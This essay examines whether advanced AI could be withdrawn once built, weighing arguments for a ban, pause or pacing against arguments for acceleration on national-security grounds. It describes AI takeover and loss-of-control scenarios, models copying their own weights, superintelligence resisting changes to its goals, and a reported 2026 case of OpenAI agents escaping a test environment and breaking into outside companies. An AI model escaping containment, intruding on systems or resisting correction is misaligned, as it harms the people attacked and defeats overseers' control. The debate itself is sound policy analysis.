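# Whether AI Development Can Be Reversed, and the Case for Restraining or Accelerating It

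## What it would mean for AI development to be irreversible

The reversibility of artificial intelligence (AI) is the question of whether people could withdraw, undo or stop advanced AI systems after companies have built them. Some researchers and company leaders think they could not, and conclude that governments must restrain development beforehand. Others answer that restraint would give rivals, above all China, a decisive advantage, and that this is the greater danger. In this debate, "irreversible" means impossible to undo, or possible to undo only through sacrifices no actor would accept. People often disagree about AI because they are thinking of different things that might be irreversible.

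Much depends on how companies make these systems. An ordinary computer program is a list of instructions written by a programmer, but modern AI learns from data, as the cosmologist Anthony Aguirre explains in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). Its core is a neural network, a mathematical structure made up of billions or trillions of numbers called weights. During training, computers repeatedly run the network on a task, score the result and adjust the weights slightly to improve the score. Nobody writes down the resulting behaviour in advance or can simply read it off the weights afterwards.

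A trained model's weights are a file, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model, which is called inference. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, takes far more computing power, or "compute", than running it does. Only a handful of companies make the specialised chips that supply compute. AI systems can also help build more capable successors, which then do the same. This process, called recursive self-improvement, could shorten the time people have to notice a mistake. Connor Martin argues in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, that if models become more capable than the people who design them, those people have by definition lost the ability to impose their will.

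### Four things that might be irreversible

People who say AI development cannot be reversed may be referring to a single model, the spread of the knowledge and hardware for making such models, society's dependence on AI, or a final outcome such as loss of control. Any one of these can be permanent while the others are not. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their intentions.

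Individual models are sometimes deleted. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, required the photo company Everalbum to destroy face-recognition data from users who had not consented, and to delete the models and algorithms it had developed from its users' photos and videos. Everalbum then closed its services. IPWatchdog's *Machine Learning Models* (2021) suggests that the company may have done so because it could not remove only the disputed data from its neural network. The order did not affect the method of face recognition, which any competitor with its own photographs could go on using.

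Know-how is much harder to take back. It spreads through publications and through people who change jobs. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* singles out two more routes, theft and distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). If an American company deletes a model after a foreign competitor has distilled it, the competitor still has its own version. Hardware is easier to take back because chips are physical goods from few suppliers, and Aguirre bases his plan for limiting AI on that. The world could therefore keep the knowledge of how to build frontier models permanently and still lose, or choose to give up, the chips needed to build them.

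A society can come to depend on a technology even when each product is easy to remove. An owner can scrap a car in a day, but a country that has arranged its towns, jobs and fuel supply around cars cannot easily give them up. AI spending may be creating a similar dependence. Martin cites a projection that AI capital expenditure could reach 2.5 percent of US gross domestic product in 2027, so a commercially harmful decision by the leading companies would probably affect the whole American economy. This figure measures investment rather than how much users rely on AI, but investment on that scale would make stopping more economically damaging.

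A machine can cause permanent harm even if it is later shut down. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener imagined a learning machine in charge of the button in a "push-button war". Engineers would have to train it on war games, because fighting enough real wars to train it would probably wipe out humanity first. If the rules for winning the games didn't match what the country wanted, the machine might win on points even if the country was destroyed. Any survivors could unplug the machine but could not undo the war.

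Such outcomes also rule out learning from experience. The AI Futures Project notes that assessing a risk after the event is no use when a single failure is irreversible and unacceptable. For illustration, the group supposes a 75 percent chance of "irreversible AI takeover" if development runs at full speed, and around 40 percent under its preferred regulation. Both figures are judgements, and the group says it is highly uncertain about the underlying questions.

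Arguments about AI often treat evidence about one of these matters as evidence about another. Nobody can erase the know-how, but that does not show that anyone will lose control of the systems built with it. Face recognition, for example, has spread widely and people still run it. Similarly, the Everalbum case does not show that a government could stop a capable system in time, because Everalbum was a known company under a court-backed regulator and its software was not acting on its own.

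### Recalls, and where the worry began

A drug company that finds a fault in a batch knows what the pills should contain, and it can trace where they went and take them back. A March 2026 column is titled *You can't recall AI like a defective drug*, and people who agree often call AI "dynamic", meaning that it learns and acts, whereas a drug is static. Because an AI's behaviour comes from training, engineers have no full specification to check it against when they look for the faulty part. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with software tools, can also send messages, change files and run programs, and switching it off does not undo those actions. If an agent managed to copy its own weights to other machines, its maker might not know how many copies to look for.

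The contrast between AI and drugs is easy to overstate. Most models do not keep learning after release, because their weights stay fixed until the developer updates them, and in 2025 Aguirre still listed continual learning among the abilities in which AI lagged. A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it faster than a drug maker can recall a drug from pharmacies, since customers never hold a copy of the model. OpenAI suspended ChatGPT in Italy in 2023 and later restored it. The contrast is stronger for open-weight models, which anyone can download, and for agents that work without close supervision.

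The underlying worry is about as old as the electronic computer. In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing compared a mind to an atomic pile. When a neutron enters a pile from outside, it causes a disturbance that dies away if the pile is below a critical size but may grow until it destroys a larger one. Turing asked whether machines had anything similar. In 1951 he gave a talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, on The '51 Society, a BBC discussion programme produced in Manchester. He argued that once machines had begun to think, they would soon outstrip human powers, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage.

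Wiener, who had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, explained how the worry could come true. He began by rejecting the popular belief that a machine can produce only what somebody put into it, and that people can therefore always interfere with it. His counterexample was a checkers program that reviewed the record of its past games and adjusted the weights of the factors it used to evaluate moves. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat the person who had programmed it. Its tactics could surprise its designer even though its list of factors was fixed.

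Unexpected behavior is dangerous when a machine is also fast, because people may react too late to stop it even if the controls work. Wiener argued that to avert a disaster, people need both the power to change a machine's course and the information to know when to use it. He compared the operators of a fast machine to patients with ataxia, who have sound muscles but fall over because they can't sense where their limbs are. With such a machine, he wrote, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". He gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner is bankrupted by unsold bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener concluded that people should be quite sure of a machine's purpose before starting it.

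In Wiener's examples, an action is irrevocable, usually a single one by one machine. He was not thinking of a file that thousands of people might copy, and the bottle factory does have an off switch. He turned to the development of science as a whole only at the end of the article. That process is so slow that no individual scientist sees much of it, and he argued that people should not simply assume that the faster they rush to use new powers, the better.

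### The Collingridge dilemma

Twenty years later the British scholar David Collingridge extended the timing problem to technology in general. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) he argued that to avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know that it has or will have them, and must still be able to change it. He thought these two conditions seldom hold at the same time. Evgeny Morozov, who chose the idea for Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012), quotes the first half of it: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". The second half is that by the time the need is plain, change has become expensive and slow.

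Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 its design and use would have been easy to change, but nobody could have predicted air pollution or the problems with leaded petrol. Decades later these effects were obvious but hard to correct, because the car had become entrenched. A technology becomes entrenched as others develop around it, so that changing it means changing many of them too.

Collingridge thought better forecasting would not solve this, so he advised people to make decisions that are easy to correct. A decision is "corrigible" if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and if the damage is small and can soon be repaired. Genus and Stirling complain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that later writers cite the dilemma far more than they engage with the rest of his work, including his advice on keeping several technical options open, managing entrenchment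 and making performance less sensitive to error. For instance, a system of many small units is easier to change than one with a few huge units that need specialised and costly infrastructure.

The philosopher Marvin Croy, in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996), identified a problem with this advice. Corrigibility costs money, and deciding how much to spend on it requires an estimate of how bad the mistakes will be, which Collingridge said nobody can know at the start. Mistakes may turn out to be trivial or rare, and when time is short, as in the search for a cure for AIDS, a less flexible course may be the reasonable one. Croy answers that knowledge comes in degrees, and that people are rarely either completely ignorant about a technology or completely too late to change it. He recommends that while knowledge is scarce, developers pursue several paths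 and make sure that some of them are easy to correct.

Both sides of the AI debate can cite Collingridge. Advocates of restraint point to the late stage, when change is hard, and their opponents point to the early one, when regulators would be guessing. Even Dario Amodei, who argues for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), holds that a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them. Croy's correction seems to fit AI better than the bare dilemma does, since evidence about the systems has been arriving while companies build them. In one respect, though, the comparison with the car is too mild. A determined society could still change a technology in Collingridge's late stage, though the change would be slow and expensive, but nobody would be able to do so after a real loss of control over AI.

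### Ban, pause, pacing and acceleration

Four policies recur in the debate, and newspapers often run the first three together as "slowing down".

A ban forbids some class of AI systems with no end date. Aguirre's proposal is close to a ban. Governments would use laws and security features in chips to cap the compute that anyone may use to train or run a model. The caps would prevent systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superior intelligence, while companies would keep building narrower or more closely supervised tools. Aguirre leaves open that humanity might choose to go further once it has the science and institutions to do so safely.

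A pause stops work on more capable models for a fixed time or until some condition holds. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that frontier developers pause when tests find dangerous capabilities. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93 percent thought leading laboratories should pause development if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

Pacing means running frontier research below its maximum speed, and Amodei explicitly excludes halting training. The AI Futures Project also counts a temporary pause as pacing, and its proposals show that the difference can be a matter of degree. A government could require companies to spend a minimum share of their compute on inference for outside customers. A minimum of 100 percent would pause training, while 70 percent would let research continue on the remaining compute. Martin attributes the preference for pacing to a "collective fatalism"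 in the industry, a belief that someone will eventually invent any technology that is possible.

Acceleration is the policy of developing and deploying AI as fast as possible, with few prior limits. Its supporters may accept that AI can cause harm but expect to repair mistakes along the way, or they may regard losing the lead to a rival as the irreversible mistake. Supporters of a ban, by contrast, think the outcome of AI development may be beyond repair but expect that governments can still contain the means of reaching it. Supporters of pacing tend to accept that the know-how will spread and hope to use the time they gain to make the systems safer.

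### From the pause letter to September 2026

In March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the businessman Elon Musk. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, thought the request was too weak and wanted an indefinite stop. Timnit Gebru, who studies the social harms of AI, thought the letter presented a science-fiction scenario that distracted from present problems. Bill Gates doubted that asking one group to pause would solve anything. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the letter lacked technical nuance about where a pause was needed. No pause followed, and AI companies invested heavily in infrastructure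 for larger models.

The later dates that matter most for this debate are these:

- August 2025: OpenAI announced GPT-5.
- 4 June 2026: Anthropic, the AI company that Amodei leads, warned that AI might soon improve itself without human oversight. It suggested a globally coordinated agreement to pause or slow the development of new frontier models for a time, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026).
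- 21 July 2026: OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into outside companies, among them the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Altman, whom Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes as a leading proponent of acceleration, later said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".
- 28 July 2026: Employees of the leading laboratories published the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. Beatrice Nolan, in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), counted senior executives among the signatories. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. In the text that Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for one, because the world lacked them and no company or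 country wanted to slow down alone.
- September 2026: Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, warned that AI could kill all of humanity by the end of the decade. Days later Amodei published his call for pacing, and within 24 hours the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with him. AI stocks fell. Martin, writing on 15 September, thought that the companies saw themselves in a prisoner's dilemma, each unwilling to slow down without some assurance that the others would not take advantage.

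## The case for restraint: advanced AI could not be recalled

Most people who want governments to limit AI before it becomes more capable rely on the same argument, whatever else they disagree about. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A sufficiently capable AI system could cause a catastrophe, or could help build another system that would.
2. Once a company has trained such a system, nobody can reliably withdraw it.
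3. Nobody can tell in advance which system will be the first of this kind.
4. Governments must therefore set limits before that system exists.

The conclusion does not specify what the limits should be. People who accept all three premises call for measures ranging from a worldwide halt to better records of where AI chips are.

### What counts as a dangerous system

Peter Barnett (2026) gives the most detailed version of the argument in *The Closing Window*. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. Barnett asks whether governments could still stop AI development if they later decided they had to, and leaves aside whether they should stop it now.

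Barnett calls an AI system "catastrophically dangerous" if it can cause catastrophic harm directly or can substantially help to develop a system that does. A system also counts if somebody could modify it to do either. A model that couldn't hurt anyone by itself is therefore dangerous in Barnett's sense if it can do enough AI research to produce a successor that could cause catastrophic harm. This broad definition makes the first premise easier to defend, because the system doesn't have to cause the harm itself. It also makes a dangerous system harder to recognise, because Barnett gives no measure of how much help is "substantial".

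Even a very capable AI might cause a disaster from which people recover. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) break one route to a permanent catastrophe into steps: a failure begins, it spreads, people fail to stop it, and they fail to recover. They argue that each step needs its own evidence, and that a worldwide disaster would not automatically mean extinction, because people live far apart and some could adapt. This objection weakens predictions of extinction more than it weakens Barnett's argument, because a government would want the power to stop a system that might kill millions even if humanity would survive.

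Barnett argues that nobody could withdraw an advanced AI system, because a model that may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a cluster of only a few. A government trying to prevent the training of a dangerous model has to watch a small number of very large sites, but once the model exists, containing it means watching every cluster that could run a copy. Even a developer that deleted its model could not prove to other countries that no copies were left.

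Barnett therefore wants any future restraint to take effect before training. Governments would cap the compute used in a training run, gather AI chips in data centres they can monitor, and restrict research that would weaken the cap. People could keep using today's models, which Barnett does not consider catastrophically dangerous.

### Fifteen ways to lose the option

Barnett lists 15 developments that could make such a cap unworkable or politically unachievable and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

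| Group | Development | Barnett's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Governments cannot find the AI chips that already exist | Difficult |
| Hardware | Governments cannot track newly made chips | Difficult |
| Hardware | Developers or states defeat the monitoring of chips | Reversible |
| Training thresholds | Developers learn to spread one training run across many small clusters | Difficult |
| Training thresholds | Algorithms keep improving, so training takes less compute | Almost impossible |
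| Training thresholds | A new kind of AI needs far less compute, or models become more capable by running for longer | Almost impossible |
| Training thresholds | Restrictions on AI research fail | Difficult |
| Dangerous models | A developer trains a catastrophically dangerous model | Almost impossible |
| Dangerous models | Someone publishes or steals the weights of such a model | Almost impossible |
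| Dangerous models | Someone releases an AI that can run and copy itself without people | Almost impossible |
| Politics | Society comes to depend on AI, or the public wants more of it | Difficult |
| Politics | AI companies gain political influence | Reversible |
| Politics | States refuse international inspection | Reversible |
| Politics | Nobody deters or punishes violations | Reversible |
| Politics | AI development spreads to more countries, or the US and China go to war | Difficult |

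The five developments that Barnett rates almost impossible to reverse all involve know-how or model weights. He rates the spread of chips as only difficult to reverse, though he also writes that a wide spread of AI hardware "might be effectively irreversible". Most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres, but if there are enough chips outside them for one large secret training run, a cap on everyone else may not help.

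Barnett is more hopeful about politics. States that refuse inspections can later accept them, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they agreed to intrusive checks on nuclear sites under the START treaties. A war between the United States and China would be harder to recover from, because it would end talks about AI and give both countries a stronger military reason to build more advanced systems.

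The developments can also cause one another. If states refuse inspections, for example, restrictions on research may fail, because no government can then check whether its rivals are running secret programmes. The ratings are Barnett's own judgements. He gives no probability for any of the 15 developments, and one that would be impossible to reverse may still be unlikely or far off.

### How better algorithms weaken a limit on compute

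A cap on compute works only while dangerous models need a lot of compute to train. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less, and Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 every year.

Suppose that training a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips today and that the compute requirement falls by a factor of *r* each year. After *t* years, training the model would take 100,000 / *r*^*t* chips of the same type, running for the same length of time. With *r* = 3, that is about 11,000 chips after two years, about 400 after five, and one after ten and a half. With *r* = 60, it is about 1,700 chips after one year, 28 after two, and one before the end of the third. Nobody knows whether either rate would last that long, and progress might slow if governments banned large experiments. But even at the lowest estimate, a limit that covers every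 dangerous training run today would miss some within a few years.

Governments would have to lower the cap for the large data centres they already monitor and extend the monitoring to smaller clusters, which have many more owners. Each extension would be more intrusive than the last. Barnett thinks limits on compute would probably no longer be feasible if a single consumer graphics card could train a dangerous model.

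The alternative is to slow the research itself. Barnett expects any restraint lasting more than a few months to need some limits on research. Governments might track leading researchers and interview them regularly about their work. The number of people involved may be manageable. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, put it in the hundreds or low thousands in *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They add that a conservative count could be much higher.

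However, researchers can move to countries that refuse to cooperate. A more serious problem is that AI systems may learn to do the research, in which case limits on human researchers would achieve much less.

### Why Barnett sees no clear point of no return

Governments could lose control during this process without knowing it. Barnett points out that nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or knows before training a model what abilities it will have. Nor does anybody know how to measure whether a particular model could set off the development of a dangerous successor by itself. Governments might discover the threshold only after crossing it, so he advises them to act early rather than wait for clearer signs.

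He recommends modest measures. Governments should find out where AI chips are and crack down on smuggling. They should encourage small buyers to rent computing power remotely instead of buying chips, and control exports of chip-making equipment so that production stays with a few suppliers. They should also support research on chip monitoring. AI companies would have to report their models' capabilities and any incidents, and governments might station permanent inspectors at the companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at nuclear plants. The United States and China could start by telling each other where their major data centres are and how capable their internal systems are.

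None of this would stop a training run. Barnett describes it as infrastructure that would make restraint possible if governments judged it necessary. A government could follow all his advice, keep the ability to stop AI development and still not know when to use it. Governments are supposed to use companies' reports to decide when to act, but Barnett also says that benchmarks often miss important abilities and that their results are hard to translate into a level of risk.

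### Only one chance to get it right

Yudkowsky and Soares make the much stronger claim that superintelligence, AI smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, would kill everyone if anybody built it with methods like today's. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they argue that developers do not design a model's goals, and that training may leave it with drives that produce good behaviour only under training conditions. They compare this to the human taste for sugar. Evolution favoured people who liked sweet food because it supplied energy, but their descendants invented sucralose, which is sweet and supplies none. They expect a superintelligence with its own goals to use the world's resources to pursue them, killing people without necessarily hating them, just as people who clear a forest need not hate the orangutans that live there.

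If that is right, nobody could correct a mistake after building such a system. Steven Adler's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes a passage in which Yudkowsky and Soares divide the problem into "before" and "after" the AI is strong enough to kill everyone and to resist changes to its goals. Engineers can test their ideas on the AI while it is too weak to do either, but once it can do both, those ideas have to work on the first try.

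Yudkowsky defends this claim in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* with examples from space flight. Engineers built the Viking 1 lander to receive new software by radio after it reached Mars. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect its battery, but the update overwrote the software that pointed its antenna. They never regained contact, so they could not send a fix. NASA lost the Mars Observer probe in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit, most likely because fuel vapours leaked during the 11-month flight, collected in the feed lines and exploded when the engine restarted. Tests on Earth had not reproduced those conditions, even though the engineers understood the physics of their probe far better than anyone understands the inside of an AI model.

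Yudkowsky rejects the obvious answer that developers can learn from a long series of weaker models. He argues that a weaker model cannot kill everyone and will know that if it reasons correctly, so its good behaviour is little evidence of what a stronger one would do, just as lending someone ten dollars doesn't show whether they would steal a billion. A commenter on the essay thought this misstates the disagreement, because the critics Yudkowsky has in mind mostly accept that there is a first critical attempt and dispute how much of what people learn from earlier systems will carry over to it. The commenter found nothing in the essay that settles that question.

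This criticism seems fair. The lost spacecraft show that lessons from tests can fail to carry over, but they don't show how often this would happen with AI. Viking 1 had landed successfully and worked for six years before the update that ended its mission.

Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, asks whether there has to be a first critical attempt. He ties the idea to the first time, if it ever comes, that AI systems could kill or disempower all humans if they tried. A review in *Lawfare* calls the book's central thesis unproven because it depends on open questions: how hard it is to achieve alignment (making an AI's goals match what people intend), whether a misaligned AI would succeed in taking over, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system.

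MIRI's researchers answer that governments do not have to accept the whole thesis. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), they ask how governments should respond if the chance of human extinction were "only" 10 percent.

### Bans, treaties and pauses

The best-known appeal for restraint since the 2023 pause letter is much milder than the book. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers will do it "safely and controllably". More than 70,000 people have signed it, including the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and Prince Harry.

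Signatories do not have to believe that superintelligence would kill everyone. The institute also mentions lost freedoms, economic obsolescence and national security risks. Its press release, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, presents AI tools as a way to solve pressing problems. The statement puts the burden of proof on the companies that want to build superintelligence. Aguirre says the public should be involved because a decision this momentous and irreversible should belong to humanity as a whole, not to companies and nations in a race.

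A ban on superintelligence alone is hard to apply if nobody can tell which training run will produce it. *Article I* of Yudkowsky and Soares's draft treaty would therefore forbid both superintelligence and activities that "materially advance toward" it. They say elsewhere that this "essentially amounts to stopping AI research and development entirely", although people could keep using existing systems such as ChatGPT. In *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, they describe the draft as an illustration and say that they are not experts in international law. The MIRI Technical Governance Team has written its own version, which would limit the size of training runs and restrict some research, perhaps for decades.

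PauseAI, a protest movement that the Dutch software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded in 2023, wants to pause the training of the most powerful general AI systems until developers know how to build them safely. The group does not expect any country or company to give up its competitive position alone, so it calls for a treaty among all members of the United Nations and an agency similar to the one that inspects nuclear facilities.

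*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a less restrictive treaty. Companies could continue AI development above a certain compute threshold under strict oversight, but a network of national AI safety institutes could order a pause if they found the risks unacceptable.

In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place. Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years. The bill counts a system as superintelligent if it matches human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", a much lower bar than being smarter than people at everything. The agency would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, but if Barnett is right about copies, it could never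 be sure that it had succeeded. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, but that it was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

### Does an unknown threshold justify stopping now?

If nobody can recognise the dangerous system in advance, governments have good reason to keep the ability to stop AI development, because they cannot wait until they have identified the system to start looking for the chips. But this does not show that they should stop today, because the threshold at which models become dangerous may be near or far. Suppose the first model generation to cross it is equally likely to be any of the next ten. The next generation then carries a 10 percent risk. If it is equally likely to be any of the next hundred, the risk is 1 percent, and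 not knowing where the threshold lies gives no reason to assume ten generations rather than a hundred.

Supporters of an immediate halt therefore also have to show that a dangerous system may come soon and that governments could not stop in time if they waited. They have to show that a halt would hold, since development might move to other countries, and that it would be worth losing the benefits of AI in the meantime. Amodei's point that researchers learn more from more capable models also counts against stopping too early.

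In *Stop AI Now*, David Krueger, an AI researcher who once studied under Bengio, concedes that continuing to develop AI may not lead to disaster. But he argues that anyone who wants to wait for better models and stop later must know where the danger begins, stop before reaching it, and make sure that nobody removes the means of stopping in the meantime. He is not optimistic about any of these.

Stopping would also take time. The US government would have to decide to stop, reach an agreement with China and then bring in the rest of the world. Meanwhile, AI companies would grow richer and more of society would come to depend on their products. Krueger adds that progress could be sudden, for example if researchers found a much better learning algorithm.

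Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a smaller disaster would persuade people in time. In *Will there be warning shots?* they argue that a superintelligence would give no warning, so any warning would have to come from a much weaker system, and people might draw the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a bioweapon, for example, AI companies could claim that the world needed better AI quickly to defend against pandemics. In *Can we adopt a wait-and-see approach?* they compare AI with primate evolution. A human brain is much like a chimpanzee's but about four times as large, and an observer who looked only at the brains would have struggled to predict which animal would walk on the moon. They conclude that people must act without waiting for certainty, which they will never have.

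These replies give good reasons to expect that a later stop would be slow and that the warnings might be poor. They give weaker reasons to think the danger is close, since a sudden jump in ability can be possible without being likely in any given year. They also weaken the case for a halt by one country. Krueger himself expects that a pause in the United States alone would last a few months, or a few years with luck, before the race resumed.

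So even people who want to stop now would have to start with much of what Barnett recommends, above all talks with China and a count of the world's AI chips. They disagree with Barnett about whether companies should be allowed to keep training more capable models while governments do this work. Barnett's measures would allow it. If one of those models turned out to be catastrophically dangerous, governments would have lost the easy way to restrain it before they were ready to use it.

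## The case for acceleration: restraint would endanger national security

People who oppose restraint can accept that a dangerous model would be hard to withdraw and still argue that a country may also lose its technological lead for good. If the US government holds back American companies while Chinese companies keep working, Americans may end up facing the same technology in the hands of a hostile government, with less power to respond.

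Supporters of acceleration argue that advanced AI will give whoever has it great military, intelligence and economic power, and that rivals will build it whatever the United States does. In their view, the American lead is small, rules would erode it, and a country that falls behind might never catch up. They conclude that restraint by the United States alone would raise the total risk, even if it made American systems safer. Officials who defend acceleration usually state only some of these claims, and the evidence for them is uneven.

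### How acceleration became US policy

The argument predates the current government. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, set up by Congress and led by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, warned that the United States was not prepared to defend itself or compete in the age of AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, went further in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He expected superintelligence to bring "a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". Later that year a congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people). Katzke and Futerman judged in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that such ideas had so far had little influence on US military and industrial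 policy.

The tone in Washington changed under Donald Trump. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris on 11 February 2025 that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He said the AI future "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" (The Washington Times, 2025). He added that he did not mean that all concerns about safety "go out the window", a qualification that Hodges noted in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (2025) but that Vance's critics often leave out.

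In July 2025 the White House turned this outlook into a programme, *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). The plan describes a race for global dominance that the United States must win as it won the space race. It recommends removing federal rules that hinder AI, speeding up permits for data centres, and limiting some federal funding for states with burdensome AI laws. It also recommends that officials review the Federal Trade Commission's past orders and seek to change any that unduly burden AI innovation. The review would cover orders such as the one that made Everalbum delete its models.

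On 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, issued an AI strategy for the Department of War, the administration's name for the Pentagon. Hegseth wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future and that "speed wins". He considered moving too slowly a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment". He told staff to weigh risks as if the country were at war, and set up a board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. He wanted the newest commercial models in military use within 30 days of their public release, under contracts that allow "any lawful use".

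Hegseth's sentence on alignment is the plainest official statement that delay is the greater danger, though he was writing about how the armed forces should use AI, not about superintelligence. He gave no estimate of either risk.

Trump repeated this argument after Amodei called for pacing in September 2026. He told reporters in Ireland that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins with AI wins" (Stanciuc, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, 2026). He conceded that guardrails were possible but said that "negative forces" were raising things that would not happen. On 29 September he vowed not to "stifle" the technology (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026).

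### What AI adds to military power

Some of the expected advantage is ordinary efficiency. Hegseth's strategy includes AI agents to help commanders with everything from planning a campaign to striking a target, and a project to turn intelligence about enemy technology into new weapons "in hours not years". Three million civilian and military staff are to have access to leading models.

A better model could become a weapon in cyber operations. Armies, power companies and hospitals run software with flaws that nobody has found yet. Whoever finds a flaw first can repair it, or use it to spy on a rival or disable the rival's equipment. This work now depends on skilled people, who are scarce, but a government with enough chips can run thousands of copies of a model at once.

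The OpenAI agents that broke into outside companies in 2026 showed that models can already do some of this work. But attacks on companies are weak evidence of how agents would do against an alert military opponent. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that an adversary's AI could threaten the systems a government uses to command its forces. A country might even enter a confrontation without knowing that a cyberattack had compromised it. They add that AI could improve a country's defences.

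Sceptics doubt that such abilities would transform the balance of power. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks nuclear states could protect their deterrents with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Inventions also have to be procured and manufactured before any army can use them. And if AI spreads gradually through economies, as electricity did, the country that adopts it best may gain more than the one that builds the best model.

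Defenders of acceleration can fairly reply that software needs no factory, so a new cyber capability can reach an army in days, and that it can do great damage without defeating a nuclear deterrent. There is therefore good reason to expect a large advantage, at least in cyber operations, but much weaker reason to expect a decisive one that would let a state overpower every rival. People who argue for acceleration often move from the first claim to the second without saying so.

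### Would rivals build it anyway?

Vance told the Paris summit that some authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their armies, intelligence services and surveillance, according to Grabien's transcript, *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*. Such governments would presumably want more capable systems. Even if a government had no interest in superintelligence, its companies might get close to it because they have commercial reasons to improve their models.

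But the claim that "rivals will build it" supports the security argument only if they would do so just as soon even if American companies slowed down. That is much less certain than that they will do so eventually. Chinese developers can distil American models and copy published methods, so they would have less to copy if American companies stopped releasing stronger models. Rendall and his co-authors add that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and that American talk of dominance might change that.

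Supporters of acceleration reply that a country cannot base its security on a rival's intentions. A government can quickly decide to race, while a country that has let its research slip may need years to recover. The United States also cannot observe every Chinese laboratory, so it is reasonable to plan for a Chinese effort larger than the visible one. But China's speed still depends partly on what the United States does, and a policy that assumes otherwise overlooks one of the few ways Washington can influence it.

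### A thin lead, and what might erode it

David Sacks, who was Trump's White House AI and crypto adviser until March 2026 and now helps lead the president's council of science advisers, said in June that the United States led China in AI by six to nine months. He warned that the country could lose that lead through overregulation, as Moriarty reported in *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* (2026). Other estimates differ, but few people claim a lead of many years.

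Even a few months can matter when models improve quickly, which is why Hegseth does not want the armed forces to rely on last year's models. A country that was six to nine months ahead could use its better model to find and repair flaws in its own systems before a rival had a comparable model. It would gain little if it did not make those repairs in time, or if someone stole the model.

Vance credited the American lead to an "open regulatory environment". He said the world would spend about $700 billion on AI in 2028, probably over half of it in the United States, and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off. He gave Europe as an example, saying that small companies there pay continuing legal costs to comply with the EU's data protection law and that some foreign ones have blocked European users.

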